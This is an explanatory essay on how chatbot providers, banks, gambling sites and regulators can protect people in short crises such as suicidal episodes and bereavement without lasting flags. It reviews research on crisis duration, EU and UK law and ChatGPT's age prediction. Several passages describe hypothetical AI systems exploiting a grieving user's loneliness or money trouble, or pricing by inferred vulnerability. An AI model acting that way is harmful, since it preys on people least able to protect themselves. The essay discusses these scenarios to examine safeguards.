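# Protecting people in a temporary crisis without labelling them for good

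## What a temporary crisis is and how long it lasts

A transient crisis state is a limited period in which distress or upheaval makes a person much easier to harm than usual. It can start with a death in the family, a suicidal episode or the weeks after a stay in a psychiatric hospital. Most people get through it, but in the meantime they may sign things they don't understand, lose money they need or come close to ending their lives. The businesses they deal with can make matters better or worse. Banks and gambling operators have long had customers in this position, and companies that run AI chatbots now have very large numbers of them. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about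 1.2 million people. To protect someone individually, a company has to notice that they are in crisis, which usually leaves a record that can outlast the crisis.

A hypothetical woman of 54 lost her husband six weeks ago. She sleeps badly and talks to a chatbot at night, sometimes about pension forms and sometimes about not seeing the point of going on. Her bank wants her to close a joint account, and she has never handled the mortgage. In the last fortnight she has started playing online slots at two in the morning because it stops her thinking. She has no psychiatric history. Two months ago, the chatbot company, the bank and the gambling site had no reason to treat her differently from anyone else.

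Her exposure to harm is a *situational vulnerability* because it comes from her circumstances rather than a lasting trait. She is an adult with no diagnosis, so she falls outside most rules that rely on a *fixed category*, a group defined by a stable attribute such as being under 18 or having a diagnosis. Suppose the bank enters "vulnerable, bereaved" on her file so that staff will be patient with her. That entry is a *flag*, something in a record that makes a system or its staff treat a person differently. The flag has become a *label* if it is still there in four years and a clerk reads it as a description of her rather than of the spring when her husband died.

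A mental health crisis is narrower than a transient crisis state. Ajmani and colleagues define it as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope. The widow may be in a mental health crisis at two in the morning and out of it by the time she rings the bank, when she is still easy to harm. Researchers have also heard little from people like her. Of the 53 American adults who told Ajmani and colleagues about turning to a chatbot in a crisis, three were over 45.

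### Suicidal crises: hours, then weeks

Most older research on suicidal thoughts asked people to look back over a month or a year, which hides faster changes. Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, used smartphone prompts to ask 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year to rate their suicidal thoughts every four to eight hours for 28 days. They did much the same with 36 psychiatric inpatients over stays that averaged ten days. In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings (29% and 28%) differed by at least a standard deviation from the one given a few hours earlier. Hopelessness and loneliness also changed within hours, but they were of little use for predicting how suicidal thoughts would change next.

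Prompts that far apart cannot show how long a peak lasts. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, 2023) followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days, with up to five ordinary surveys a day and, on some days, bursts of six surveys ten minutes apart. In each survey, participants rated the strength of their desire to die by suicide and of their intent at that moment. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average. The estimate depended heavily on how often participants were surveyed. The average spell of severe desire was 9.5 hours based on the ordinary surveys alone and 1.4 hours based on the bursts alone. Intent faded faster than desire. A person's current intent predicted later intent for only two or three hours, whereas current desire predicted later desire for about 20 hours.

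These are the best numbers available, but they have limitations. Participants answered 39% of the surveys on average, their mean age was 29, and Coppersmith acknowledges that some of the measured change may be noise in the answers. The direct count of episodes leaves out any that continued into a night's sleep, which makes it less useful for a case like the widow's, where the night is the worst part. The study also measured thoughts rather than acts.

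Suicidal thoughts can recur for years even when each peak is short. Half of Coppersmith's participants had had them on at least 1,825 days of their lives, the equivalent of five years. *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* (Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a third of people still have such thoughts after two years. Wide swings in intensity may also be a bad sign, since *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* reports a link between variability and past suicide attempts. In an interview with Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside says that people at the worst point do not realise they are unlikely to feel this strongly in a few days, or even a few hours. The repeated surveys support her claim that the peak is short, but they do not rule out another one the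 following week.

Suicide risk falls more slowly after psychiatric discharge. A meta-analysis of 100 studies, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, found 484 suicides per 100,000 person-years after discharge (one person-year is one person followed for one year). The rate was 1,132 in studies that covered only the first three months, and still 277 in those with more than ten years of follow-up. The world rate was 11.4 in 2012. Annual rates can make short periods sound deadlier than they are. A rate of 1,132 means that about 0.28% of patients die by suicide within three months, the same figure given by UNSW, the Australian university where the study's leader, Matthew Large, works. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a 2026 review, adds that people admitted to hospital are already more severely ill than the general population, so the stay need not be the only cause of the higher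 risk.

In *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge*, Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues (2026) reviewed the medical records of 140 people in Sweden who died by suicide in 2015 within three months of leaving a psychiatric ward. The median time to death was 32 days. It would have been about 45 if the deaths had been spread evenly over the three months, so more of them happened early, but a week or two of extra care would not cover most of them. Only older age distinguished earlier deaths from later ones; past attempts, diagnosis and a doctor's note of raised risk did not. Because everyone in the sample died, the study cannot show who is at risk of suicide after discharge. Its findings are evidence against using the usual risk markers to decide how long aftercare should last, and Berge and colleagues favour prompt follow-up for all discharged patients.

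The ten-year figure is a poor argument for permanently marking everyone who has ever been an inpatient. At a rate of 277 per 100,000, more than 99.7% of them would not die by suicide in a given year. In the UNSW statement, Large recommends easier long-term access to care.

### Grief: months, and for some people years

*Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief* (Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues, 2002) uses measurements from before the death, which studies of grief rarely have. The researchers started from a survey of 1,532 married people in the Detroit area, traced those who later lost a spouse, and interviewed them 6 and 18 months after the death. The 205 people who gave both interviews had answered the survey about two and a half years before the death, on average. The researchers grouped them by depressive symptoms, counting someone as changed only if their score had moved by a set amount from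 their own earlier level.

| Pattern | Depression before the death | At 6 months | At 18 months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient | Low | Unchanged | Unchanged | 45.9% |
| Chronic grief | Low | Raised | Raised | 15.6% |
| Common grief | Low | Raised | Back to earlier level | 10.7% |
| Depressed, then improved | High | Lower | Lower | 10.2% |
| Chronic depression | High | Unchanged | Unchanged | 7.8% |
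| Delayed improvement | High | Unchanged | Lower | 4.9% |
| Delayed grief | Low | Unchanged | Raised | 3.9% |
| Improved, then relapsed | High | Lower | Back to earlier level | 1.0% |

The third row shows the course that "temporary crisis" suggests, in which people get worse and then recover, and only 22 people followed it. Of the 54 whose depression had risen by the six-month interview, 32 still had raised depression a year later. On these numbers, a widow who is doing badly at six months is more likely than not to be doing badly at eighteen months.

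The study provides little information about week six, because its first interview after the death came at six months. Someone could have struggled badly before then and still been classed as resilient. The study's participants were also 72 on average, an age at which the death of a spouse is less of a surprise than it is at 54. *The Psychobiology of Bereavement and Health*, which reviews later work by Bonanno's group, notes that most resilient people still went through temporary distress, yearning and intrusive thoughts.

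*The Multidimensional Nature of Resilience to Spousal Loss (2017)* more sharply challenges the finding that a large share of people are resilient. It followed 421 Australians who had lost a spouse and looked at five measures instead of one. On life satisfaction, 66% looked resilient, but on negative feelings only 19% did. Only 8% were resilient on all five measures, and 20% were resilient on none. Whether most widowed people "cope" seems to depend a good deal on what researchers ask them. A bank or chatbot provider has the same problem if it sees only one part of a customer's life, because a widow whose direct debits are in order again may still lie awake at night.

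Psychiatry's two diagnostic manuals differ on how soon grief can be diagnosed as a disorder. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 allows a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder 6 months after the death, and the American DSM-5-TR after 12, according to *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder*. The diagnosis requires severe longing for, or preoccupation with, the dead person, not just sadness. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* explains that clinicians using the ICD-11 must wait longer than 6 months if the person's culture expects a longer period of acute grief.

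Estimates of how many people reach that point vary. *When the body speaks of loss* gives 3 to 10% of bereaved adults, while *The relationship between social acknowledgment and prolonged grief symptoms* gives 7 to 14%, and up to 49% after a traumatic loss. Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, urges caution with such figures. Eisma criticises a recent meta-analysis for including studies whose questionnaires did not match the current criteria.

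### How long a safeguard should last

How long extra care should last depends on the crisis. For a chatbot that has just read a message about suicide, Coppersmith's figures suggest about a day, well past the end of the conversation, because suicidal desire lingers after intent has dropped. The chance of another peak is a reason to keep paying some extra attention, though less, over the following weeks. After a psychiatric discharge, the evidence supports at least three months of extra care. The widow's bank should continue its extra care for months, and six months is a sensible time to ask her how she is managing.

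Help should not stop automatically at six months. That is the earliest point at which prolonged grief disorder can be diagnosed under ICD-11, and it doesn't mean grief should be over by then. A safeguard that lapsed automatically at six months would remove protection from people with lasting grief just as they first qualified for treatment. Setting a review date, with an easy way to extend the safeguard, avoids this and still prevents a forgotten flag from staying in place for years.

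Some people are more likely than others to need the extension. *Trajectories of prolonged grief one to six years after a natural disaster* (Sveen, Bergh Johannesson and colleagues, 2018) found that, among Swedish tourists who survived the 2004 tsunami and lost someone in it, 48% were recovering slowly and 11% had chronic grief. Losing a child was the strongest predictor of chronic grief. A study described by Florida State University found that depressive symptoms rose after widowhood whatever a person's earlier psychological resilience, but that in women only high resilience predicted a return to the old level two years later. *Trajectories of resilience and dysfunction following potential trauma* (2018), a review of 54 studies, found a pattern of delayed problems in 22 of the 67 sets of results it compared, so a customer who says in the first month that she is fine should be able to change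 her answer.

Sixteen people in Bonanno's sample were depressed before the death and stayed depressed afterwards. People like them are not in a temporary crisis, so a bereavement flag renewed every few months does not fit their situation. They need treatment and any adjustments they ask for.

### Layers, labels and harm done by protection

The best-known statement of the worry about labels is *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability: Layers Not Labels* (2009), by the Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna. Luna was writing about medical research, where ethics guidelines list vulnerable groups, such as children and prisoners, and call for special protection for their members. Such lists treat vulnerability as a fixed property of everyone in the group. Luna argues that it arises from the relation between a person and their situation, and comes in layers that can differ, overlap and be removed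 one at a time. In Luna's example, living in a country that does not respect reproductive rights gives a woman one layer of vulnerability, and being poor there adds another, but being a woman does not in itself make her vulnerable.

The widow has several layers. She is grieving and short of sleep, she is in sole charge of money for the first time, and she can gamble on her phone all night. The bank can help her manage the money by giving her one named contact and more time for the forms. That doesn't address her access to gambling, which might outlast her grief, but the bank doesn't need to know about the gambling to help with the mortgage. Thinking in layers limits what each company has to find out and do.

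Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds, in *Vulnerability: New Essays in Ethics and Feminist Philosophy* (2014), sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes with being human, because everyone has a body that can fail and attachments that can end. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances, and may be brief or lasting. Pathogenic vulnerability is situational vulnerability that arises from abusive or unjust relations and institutions. They include cases where a measure meant to help makes a person more vulnerable. If the bank froze the joint account to protect the widow from fraud, and she then missed a mortgage payment, her new vulnerability would be pathogenic. A chatbot that broke off whenever she mentioned death could leave her more alone when she has nobody else to talk to. The documented harms of lasting flags also belong in this category.

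In a 2019 paper, Luna expresses distrust of taxonomies as a practical tool but makes much the same demand. Luna argues that the first duty towards someone with a layer of vulnerability is not to make that layer worse, and that removing or reducing it comes second.

Both accounts face an objection that Carol Levine, Ruth Faden and colleagues raised against research ethics in 2004. They argued that guidelines had come to count so many groups as vulnerable that hardly anyone was left out, so the term no longer identified who needed extra care. The objection is stronger when circumstances can make someone vulnerable, as they now can under some regulators' definitions of a vulnerable customer, because anyone can be bereaved. Luna replies that lists of vulnerable groups inflate the term, since the only way to recognise a new problem on a list is to add another group. Although anyone can acquire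 a layer of vulnerability, it doesn't follow that everyone has one now or that everyone has the same one. The 2019 paper also proposes ranking layers by how likely they are to cause harm, how bad the harm would be and whether they trigger other layers, as the widow's sleeplessness might trigger her gambling.

The reply works only if somebody names the layer and says which harm it exposes the person to, which companies often fail to do. A note such as "Cannot take in long letters at the moment; ring her instead" meets this condition, but the single word "vulnerable" in a customer file does not, so the objection still holds against that use of the term. Luna's method also requires judgement about one person at a time, which a research ethics committee can supply more easily than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

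## When the law treats a customer as vulnerable

Consumer law has to work for millions of sales, so lawmakers used to name the groups that needed extra protection rather than consider each person's circumstances, as a research ethics committee can. Someone like the widow of 54 belongs to none of those groups. Europe and Britain are now moving towards judging vulnerability by circumstances, which helps her, but the change has started an argument about how much a company must know about her before the law protects her.

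### The average consumer and the listed groups

The main EU law here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers what businesses do to sell to consumers before, during and after a sale. Its usual benchmark is the "average consumer", an imaginary person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A practice is unfair if it falls below the standard of care that consumers can expect from an honest trader and is likely to materially distort this person's decisions. A sales technique that works only on people who were bereaved a few weeks ago may therefore pass the test, because the average consumer is not recently bereaved.

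Article 5(3) makes an exception when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are especially vulnerable to it because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. A court then judges the practice from the viewpoint of an average member of that group. Read literally, the list is closed and does not include bereavement. The European Commission reads it more loosely, though its reading does not bind the courts. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) point out in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* that the Commission, in its 2024 review of consumer law, treated the list as non-exhaustive and said that vulnerability could depend on context, including a person's mood.

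Article 5(3) protects people without identifying or labelling any of them, because it changes the standard for judging a commercial practice. A court could find that an advertisement exploits people with dementia without knowing who saw it, and the advertiser would not need a list of customers with dementia to comply.

A separate rule, Article 9(c), comes closer to the widow's situation. It is part of the directive's rules on aggressive selling, which means harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice. One factor in deciding whether selling was aggressive is whether the trader exploited a specific misfortune, grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, to influence the purchase. This fits well if a headstone salesman reads the death notice, calls on the widow and tells her that the price is good for today only. But the trader must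 be aware of the misfortune. The gambling company that sends her a bonus offer at two in the morning doesn't know that her husband has died, so the article probably doesn't help her there.

### A proposal to count misfortune

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would apply directly in every member state, in place of 27 national versions of the directive. The proposal is not yet law. When it came out, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not yet taken positions on it, and they can change any of its articles. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force.

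The new Article 5(3) would cover disability, age, credulity, or a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog traces the quoted words to Article 9(c). The Commission has moved a phrase about exploiting one customer's known misfortune into the general test of who counts as vulnerable.

Legal scholars and industry disagree somewhat about how much this changes. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome it as a clarification that writes down how lawyers already read the directive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, describes it as an expanded definition. "Clarification" seems to describe the idea better, given the Commission's earlier reading. The practical effect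 could still be large, because a trader can dispute the Commission's interpretation of an old list far more easily than the words of a regulation.

The new test sets a high threshold. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) names financial pressure, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness as conditions that may change how a person responds to commercial pressure. Exhaustion or loneliness alone might not be grave enough to meet the test, but a recent death in the family probably would be. A suicidal crisis clearly would be, though few traders could foresee one that lasts an hour or two. The test does suit temporary crises in one respect, because a circumstance counts only while it impairs judgement, so nobody has to remove a bereaved customer from a protected group when she recovers.

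Two other articles deal with *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to work out what someone is like. Article 12 would ban traders from using profiling to advertise to anyone they are reasonably certain is under 18. It would also ban advertising to people of any age if the profiling draws on specially protected data, such as data about health or religion. The EU already has similar rules for online platforms, and the article would extend them to other traders. Only the second ban would help an adult in crisis. An app could not use an inference that the widow was depressed to choose an advertisement for her, but it could probably still use the fact that she was awake at two in the morning, which is not in itself health data.

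In February 2026, nine months before the proposal, Busch and colleagues pointed out that the existing ban for platforms does not stop advertisers from exploiting insecurity, fear or stress. They recommended a new ban on personalised advertising that exploits temporary vulnerabilities. The Commission's impact assessment also favoured a ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities more generally, but, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes, Article 12 contains no such ban.

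Article 13 does protect adults. It would ban personalised pricing based on profiling that is reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The journalist Meineck (2026) confirms in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* ("Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a wimpy law") that a particular misfortune is among the criteria for vulnerability. Here too the Commission went against the advice of Busch and colleagues, who thought a pricing ban should cover only minors, if anyone, because traders would struggle to recognise other vulnerable people.

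Busch and colleagues describe personalised advertising as widespread and the evidence on personalised pricing as inconclusive. Yet the proposal protects a bereaved adult against personalised pricing and leaves out much personalised advertising.

Some of the other articles again base protection on age. Article 15 would ban the sale of loot boxes (paid virtual surprise packages in games) to minors. Adults would see the odds and could switch the boxes off. Meineck finds it strange that the same law would protect a vulnerable adult from a personalised price but not from a loot box. Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI, and also relies mostly on an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly because it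 worried about disrupting business models and the consumer's experience. An off switch is a weak safeguard for someone who is using the feature to stop herself thinking, because she has to use the switch when she least wants to.

### Is everyone vulnerable online?

Some scholars think it is a mistake to look for vulnerable consumers at all. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that "digital vulnerability" affects everyone. They attribute this to companies designing the online spaces in which people make choices, having continuing relationships with their customers, and holding data on how each customer can be influenced. An online shop can watch what a shopper does, test different approaches and use the one that works, whereas in a street market she can walk away from a pushy seller who knows nothing about her. On this view even a calm,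 well-informed person is vulnerable, and the law should look at what the company has built.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed that the new law treat the exploitation of digital vulnerability as a breach of the care that a trader owes its customers. They also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show that its design does not exploit people. They argue that a customer has little chance of proving manipulation because she can see an offer but not the experiments that led to it.

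*Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, takes a similar line. It recommends redefining the average consumer to reflect every consumer's potential vulnerability online, and requiring businesses to prove that they comply once a consumer has signalled possible misconduct. It also recommends banning personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities, and prices based on tracking or profiling unless they are reductions. In support, BEUC describes profiles that companies build and trade using keywords such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior". The purpose of these labels is to sell, and the people they describe may never learn of them.

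Busch and colleagues would keep the average consumer standard. They accept that the line between average and vulnerable consumers is getting harder to draw, but argue that the term "vulnerable" loses its legal meaning if it covers every consumer. Levine, Faden and colleagues made the same objection to research ethics guidelines in 2004, and it applies here too. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators, universities and companies, published the report by Busch and colleagues. Apple, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and TikTok were among the members that supported the project, though the report states that its views are the authors' alone.

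They also think the average-consumer standard is more flexible than its critics allow. In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case about an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside its loans, the EU's Court of Justice held that judges may take account of cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in how people decide. The bias must be likely to affect a reasonably careful person enough to distort their behaviour materially. This helps against tricks that work on most people but does little for the widow, because bereavement impairs her judgement and most consumers are not recently bereaved at any given time. Busch and colleagues would cover cases like hers by writing into the law that vulnerability can depend on the situation.

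A large advantage of the universal view for people in a temporary crisis is that a company need not find out who they are. If a bonus offer at two in the morning is unfair to everyone, the gambling site has no reason to ask why a particular customer is awake. But a rule for everyone cannot give the widow extra time to deal with the mortgage. The critics of CERRE's position have their strongest argument on manipulation, because nobody loses much if the whole public is protected from it. Their argument is much weaker for help that takes staff time, because somebody has to decide who gets it. The Commission's draft keeps a separate test for vulnerable consumers, which is closer to CERRE's position than to Helberger's.

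### Would the law make companies pry?

The most serious objection to counting circumstances is that it could harm the people it protects by putting them under closer watch. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), an industry-backed think tank that works on data policy, made this argument in *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), six months before the proposal appeared. The paper argues that because vulnerability changes with people's health, finances and social lives, a company that must not exploit vulnerable people will want to know who is vulnerable at each moment. To find out, it may continually collect or infer data about health, behaviour and state of mind. It may also keep the data to prove later that it did nothing wrong.

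CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) reports that participants at an industry-convened discussion in September raised the same worry and linked it to the data protection principle that companies should collect no more data than they need. CIPL would instead precisely define and ban unfair conduct, such as interfaces that manipulate people or consent requests that wear them down. In this respect CIPL is close to Helberger, since both would have regulators examine the company's conduct rather than the customer's condition.

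Articles 12 and 13 address much of the objection. Neither requires a trader to gather or analyse further data to find out which customers are minors or vulnerable, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. The pricing ban in Article 13 also applies only if the trader knows of the vulnerability with reasonable certainty, so a shop that knows nothing about the widow does not breach it by charging her a personalised price. If anything, the incentive is the opposite of the one CIPL feared, since a careful company may prefer not to know which customers are vulnerable in order to avoid liability.

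Meineck objects that a company can still charge a vulnerable person a personalised price unless it knows with sufficient certainty that they are vulnerable. The two complaints about the article conflict, and its wording supports Meineck's. Automated pricing makes the problem worse. Suppose an insurer's system finds that people who ask for quotes late at night accept higher prices, and charges the widow more. The insurer's database doesn't record that she is bereaved, and no employee knows it. It would be hard to show that the insurer knew of her vulnerability with reasonable certainty, even though it profited from it. If the system had inferred "recently widowed" and used that to set the price, the case against the insurer would be much stronger.

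The industry's argument is stronger against Article 5(3), which depends on what a trader could reasonably foresee. CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), a response to the published text, focuses on this wording and warns that it could force digital services to monitor users' behaviour and process sensitive information. The promise that traders need not process more data appears in Articles 12 and 13, so CCIA has reason to ask what happens under Article 5(3).

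Still, the foreseeability test is already in the 2005 directive, and it concerns the effect of a practice on a group. A company that sells funeral plans can foresee that many of its customers are grieving without knowing which ones, and it can meet the standard by removing the countdown timer from its website. A system that treats each customer differently is a harder case, because the company's own data may show that it could have foreseen the harm to a particular person. Lawmakers could settle this by repeating in Article 5(3) that traders need not collect more data. On the present text, CIPL's argument supports that amendment but gives little reason to leave circumstances out of the law.

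BEUC's examples of advertising keywords suggest that at least some companies had sensitive profiles of consumers before anyone proposed the law. In the Commission's review, which CIPL cites, 37% of consumers had the impression that a company knew about their vulnerabilities and used them for commercial purposes. CIPL stresses that this is only an impression, and it is weak evidence of what companies do.

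### AI that exploits a person's situation

The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule on vulnerability. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Disability under this rule means a long-term impairment, so a brief suicidal crisis in someone without a lasting condition would not obviously qualify. A person in a temporary crisis has to rely mainly on the words about a social or economic situation.

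The Commission's guidelines on the banned practices, published that month, treat a social or economic situation as fairly stable in principle, but accept that temporary circumstances such as unemployment or too much debt may count. They exclude loneliness, on the ground that anyone may experience it and it is not specific in a social or economic sense. The same sentence excludes "grievances", which ordinarily means complaints, but if the drafters meant grief, bereavement is excluded too. The guidelines are not binding, and only the courts can settle the point.

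If the widow lost half the household income when her husband died, a chatbot that exploited her money troubles to sell her a ruinous loan might fall under Article 5(1)(b). A companion chatbot that exploited her loneliness to keep her paying would not, at least on the Commission's reading. According to its guidelines, exploiting loneliness may instead fall under Article 5(1)(a), which bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. That rule applies whether or not the person belongs to a vulnerable group, but it requires proof of a banned technique, and a chatbot that is merely warm and always available may not be using one.

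Excluding loneliness because anyone may experience it is odd from the point of view of consumer protection, since that doesn't make people less easy to harm while they are lonely. It is a sensible reason not to treat all lonely people as a protected group, but a worse reason to let a company exploit one of them.

### The British definition and its four drivers

British financial regulation has gone furthest in taking a person's circumstances into account when deciding who is vulnerable. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and lenders, issued guidance in 2021, known as FG21/1, that defines a vulnerable customer as someone who, because of their personal circumstances, is especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not act with appropriate care. This definition recognises that the firm's conduct affects the risk of harm. The widow is more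 likely to be harmed by a bank that sends her twelve forms than by one that gives her a named contact.

The FCA groups the circumstances under four "drivers" of vulnerability.

| Driver | What it covers | How it might apply to the widow |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Conditions that affect everyday tasks, including mental illness and addiction | She sleeps badly, and her gambling could become an addiction |
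| Life events | Bereavement, job loss, the end of a relationship, new caring duties | Her husband died six weeks ago |
| Resilience | Low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks | She may have lost much of the household's income |
| Capability | Low confidence with money, poor literacy or digital skills | She has never handled the mortgage |

Bereavement is a life event, but its effects also fall under the other three drivers, and they don't all end at the same time. A bereaved customer may learn to manage the mortgage within two months but still be short of money after two years. If a bank records only "bereaved", its staff cannot tell which problem they are supposed to help with or when the help can stop. The drivers are more useful as a list of questions for staff than as four new categories of customer.

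The definition is also very wide. An FCA survey in October 2020, during the pandemic, found that 27.7 million UK adults (53%) had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. Levine's objection applies fully to a category this large. The FCA answers that vulnerability is a spectrum of risk, and that having a characteristic does not mean a person will come to harm. It expects firms to learn what their customers are likely to need, design products and letters accordingly, train staff to notice signs of difficulty and check the results. Firms can do much of this without knowing anything about individual customers, for example by writing a clear letter about closing a joint account, which helps every bereaved customer who receives it.

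The FCA also expects firms to respond to the needs of individual customers, which is harder. Someone at the bank has to learn that the widow's husband has died and, in most cases, make a note. The European test can be applied to a sales practice without knowing who its victims are. Firms following the British guidance are expected to give more help, so they need to know more about their customers, and they use flags to record what they learn.

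### Deciding after a scam

Another set of British rules avoids much of this problem because a customer's vulnerability matters only after a fraud has happened. They cover *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required payment firms to reimburse most victims of this fraud within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that sent the money and the firm that received it normally split the cost equally.

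A bank can usually deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear, specific warning that the payment was probably a scam. It can do neither if the customer was vulnerable when they made the payment and this materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The regulator uses the FCA's definition and accepts that the vulnerability may be temporary. The bank must assess each case individually.

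Suppose someone rings the widow, claiming to be from her late husband's pension provider, and persuades her to move £6,000 to a "safe" account. She taps through a warning on her phone without taking it in. Her bank does not know that her husband has died. When she claims, it has to consider whether grief and lack of sleep affected her ability to see through the caller. If they did, it has to repay the full £6,000, even if ignoring the warning would otherwise count as gross negligence. She does not need to have had a flag on her account or to have described herself as vulnerable beforehand.

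Assessing vulnerability after the event suits short crises particularly well. In Coppersmith's study, an elevated suicidal state lasts one to three hours on average, so a bank could rarely flag a customer in time and would be even less likely to remove the flag promptly. After the event, the bank can consider one payment on a known date and ask what was happening in the customer's life that day, without having to predict anything.

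One drawback of the rule is that the widow must explain her grief to a fraud team while she is still grieving. People who feel ashamed of having fallen for a scam may not claim at all. Two banks may treat the same story differently, because each must decide whether vulnerability had a "material" effect. Some argue that guaranteed refunds make customers careless, although this is hard to apply to someone who could not take in a warning. The claim may also lead the bank to write "vulnerable" on the widow's file, which would give her the flag when it is no longer needed to decide her case.

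The rules cover only bank transfers within the UK that a fraudster obtained by deception, not card payments or money that the widow loses to a licensed gambling site. A refund also cannot repair every kind of harm. A chatbot provider may have no second chance to assess a suicidal user, so it has to decide in advance whom to protect and on what signs.

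## Choosing whom to protect: everyone, a category or people in a given state

A chatbot provider deciding in advance whom to protect has three basic options. It can protect a fixed category of people, such as everyone under 18. It can offer *universal protection*, with safeguards for everyone in a given transaction or conversation, so that nobody has to identify the people in trouble. Or it can offer *state-based protection*, with safeguards that start when a person shows signs of a crisis and stop when it has passed. Banks, gambling operators and regulators have the same choice.

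| | Fixed category (an age limit) | Universal protection | State-based protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it misses | Adults in crisis, and minors who pass as adults | People who need individual help, such as extra time | People who show no recognisable sign |
| Whom it restricts wrongly | Adults who look like minors to the system, and minors who would have been fine | Everyone who would have been fine, usually only slightly | People whose words or habits resemble a crisis |
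| What data it needs | A date of birth, usage patterns, a face or an identity document | None about the individual | Conversations or behaviour, which may reveal a person's health |
| How a person leaves it | By growing up or proving their age | Nobody leaves, though some rules allow a waiver | The crisis passes and the company ends the safeguard |
| How easily people evade it | Easily, with a false birth date or someone else's account | Customers have little reason to, but sellers may look for exemptions | Easily, by saying nothing or using another service |

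### How an age limit works in practice

*Age-gating* means allowing or restricting a service according to a user's stated, verified or predicted age. The simplest version asks for a date of birth when someone opens an account. It costs almost nothing and collects little data, but a child of 12 can get past it by typing an earlier year.

OpenAI has therefore added a model to ChatGPT that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and the pattern of use over time. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave, and OpenAI applies the safer settings when it is unsure.

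Users whom the model classifies as minors keep their accounts but move to a version called ChatGPT for Teens. It limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. In January 2026 the list also included depictions of self-harm. Parents who have linked their account can set quiet hours and be notified if the system detects signs of acute distress.

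Adults can appeal a wrong age prediction through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. Until an adult completes this check, the prediction can change, so they may lose the adult version after months of using it.

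The help page does not explain how much each signal counts, so an outsider cannot tell whether starting to chat at two in the morning would make the model more likely to classify the 54-year-old widow as a teenager. If the model did reclassify her, she would have to show her face to a camera to get her previous version back. She could also leave the teen settings on, which would probably do her little harm.

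The model misclassifies some adults as minors and some minors as adults. The Decoder and Sherwood News, both citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT has roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, according to The Decoder, so at that rate about 12 million of them would get the adult version. The 12% rate is for the system around its launch, and OpenAI has said it keeps refining the model.

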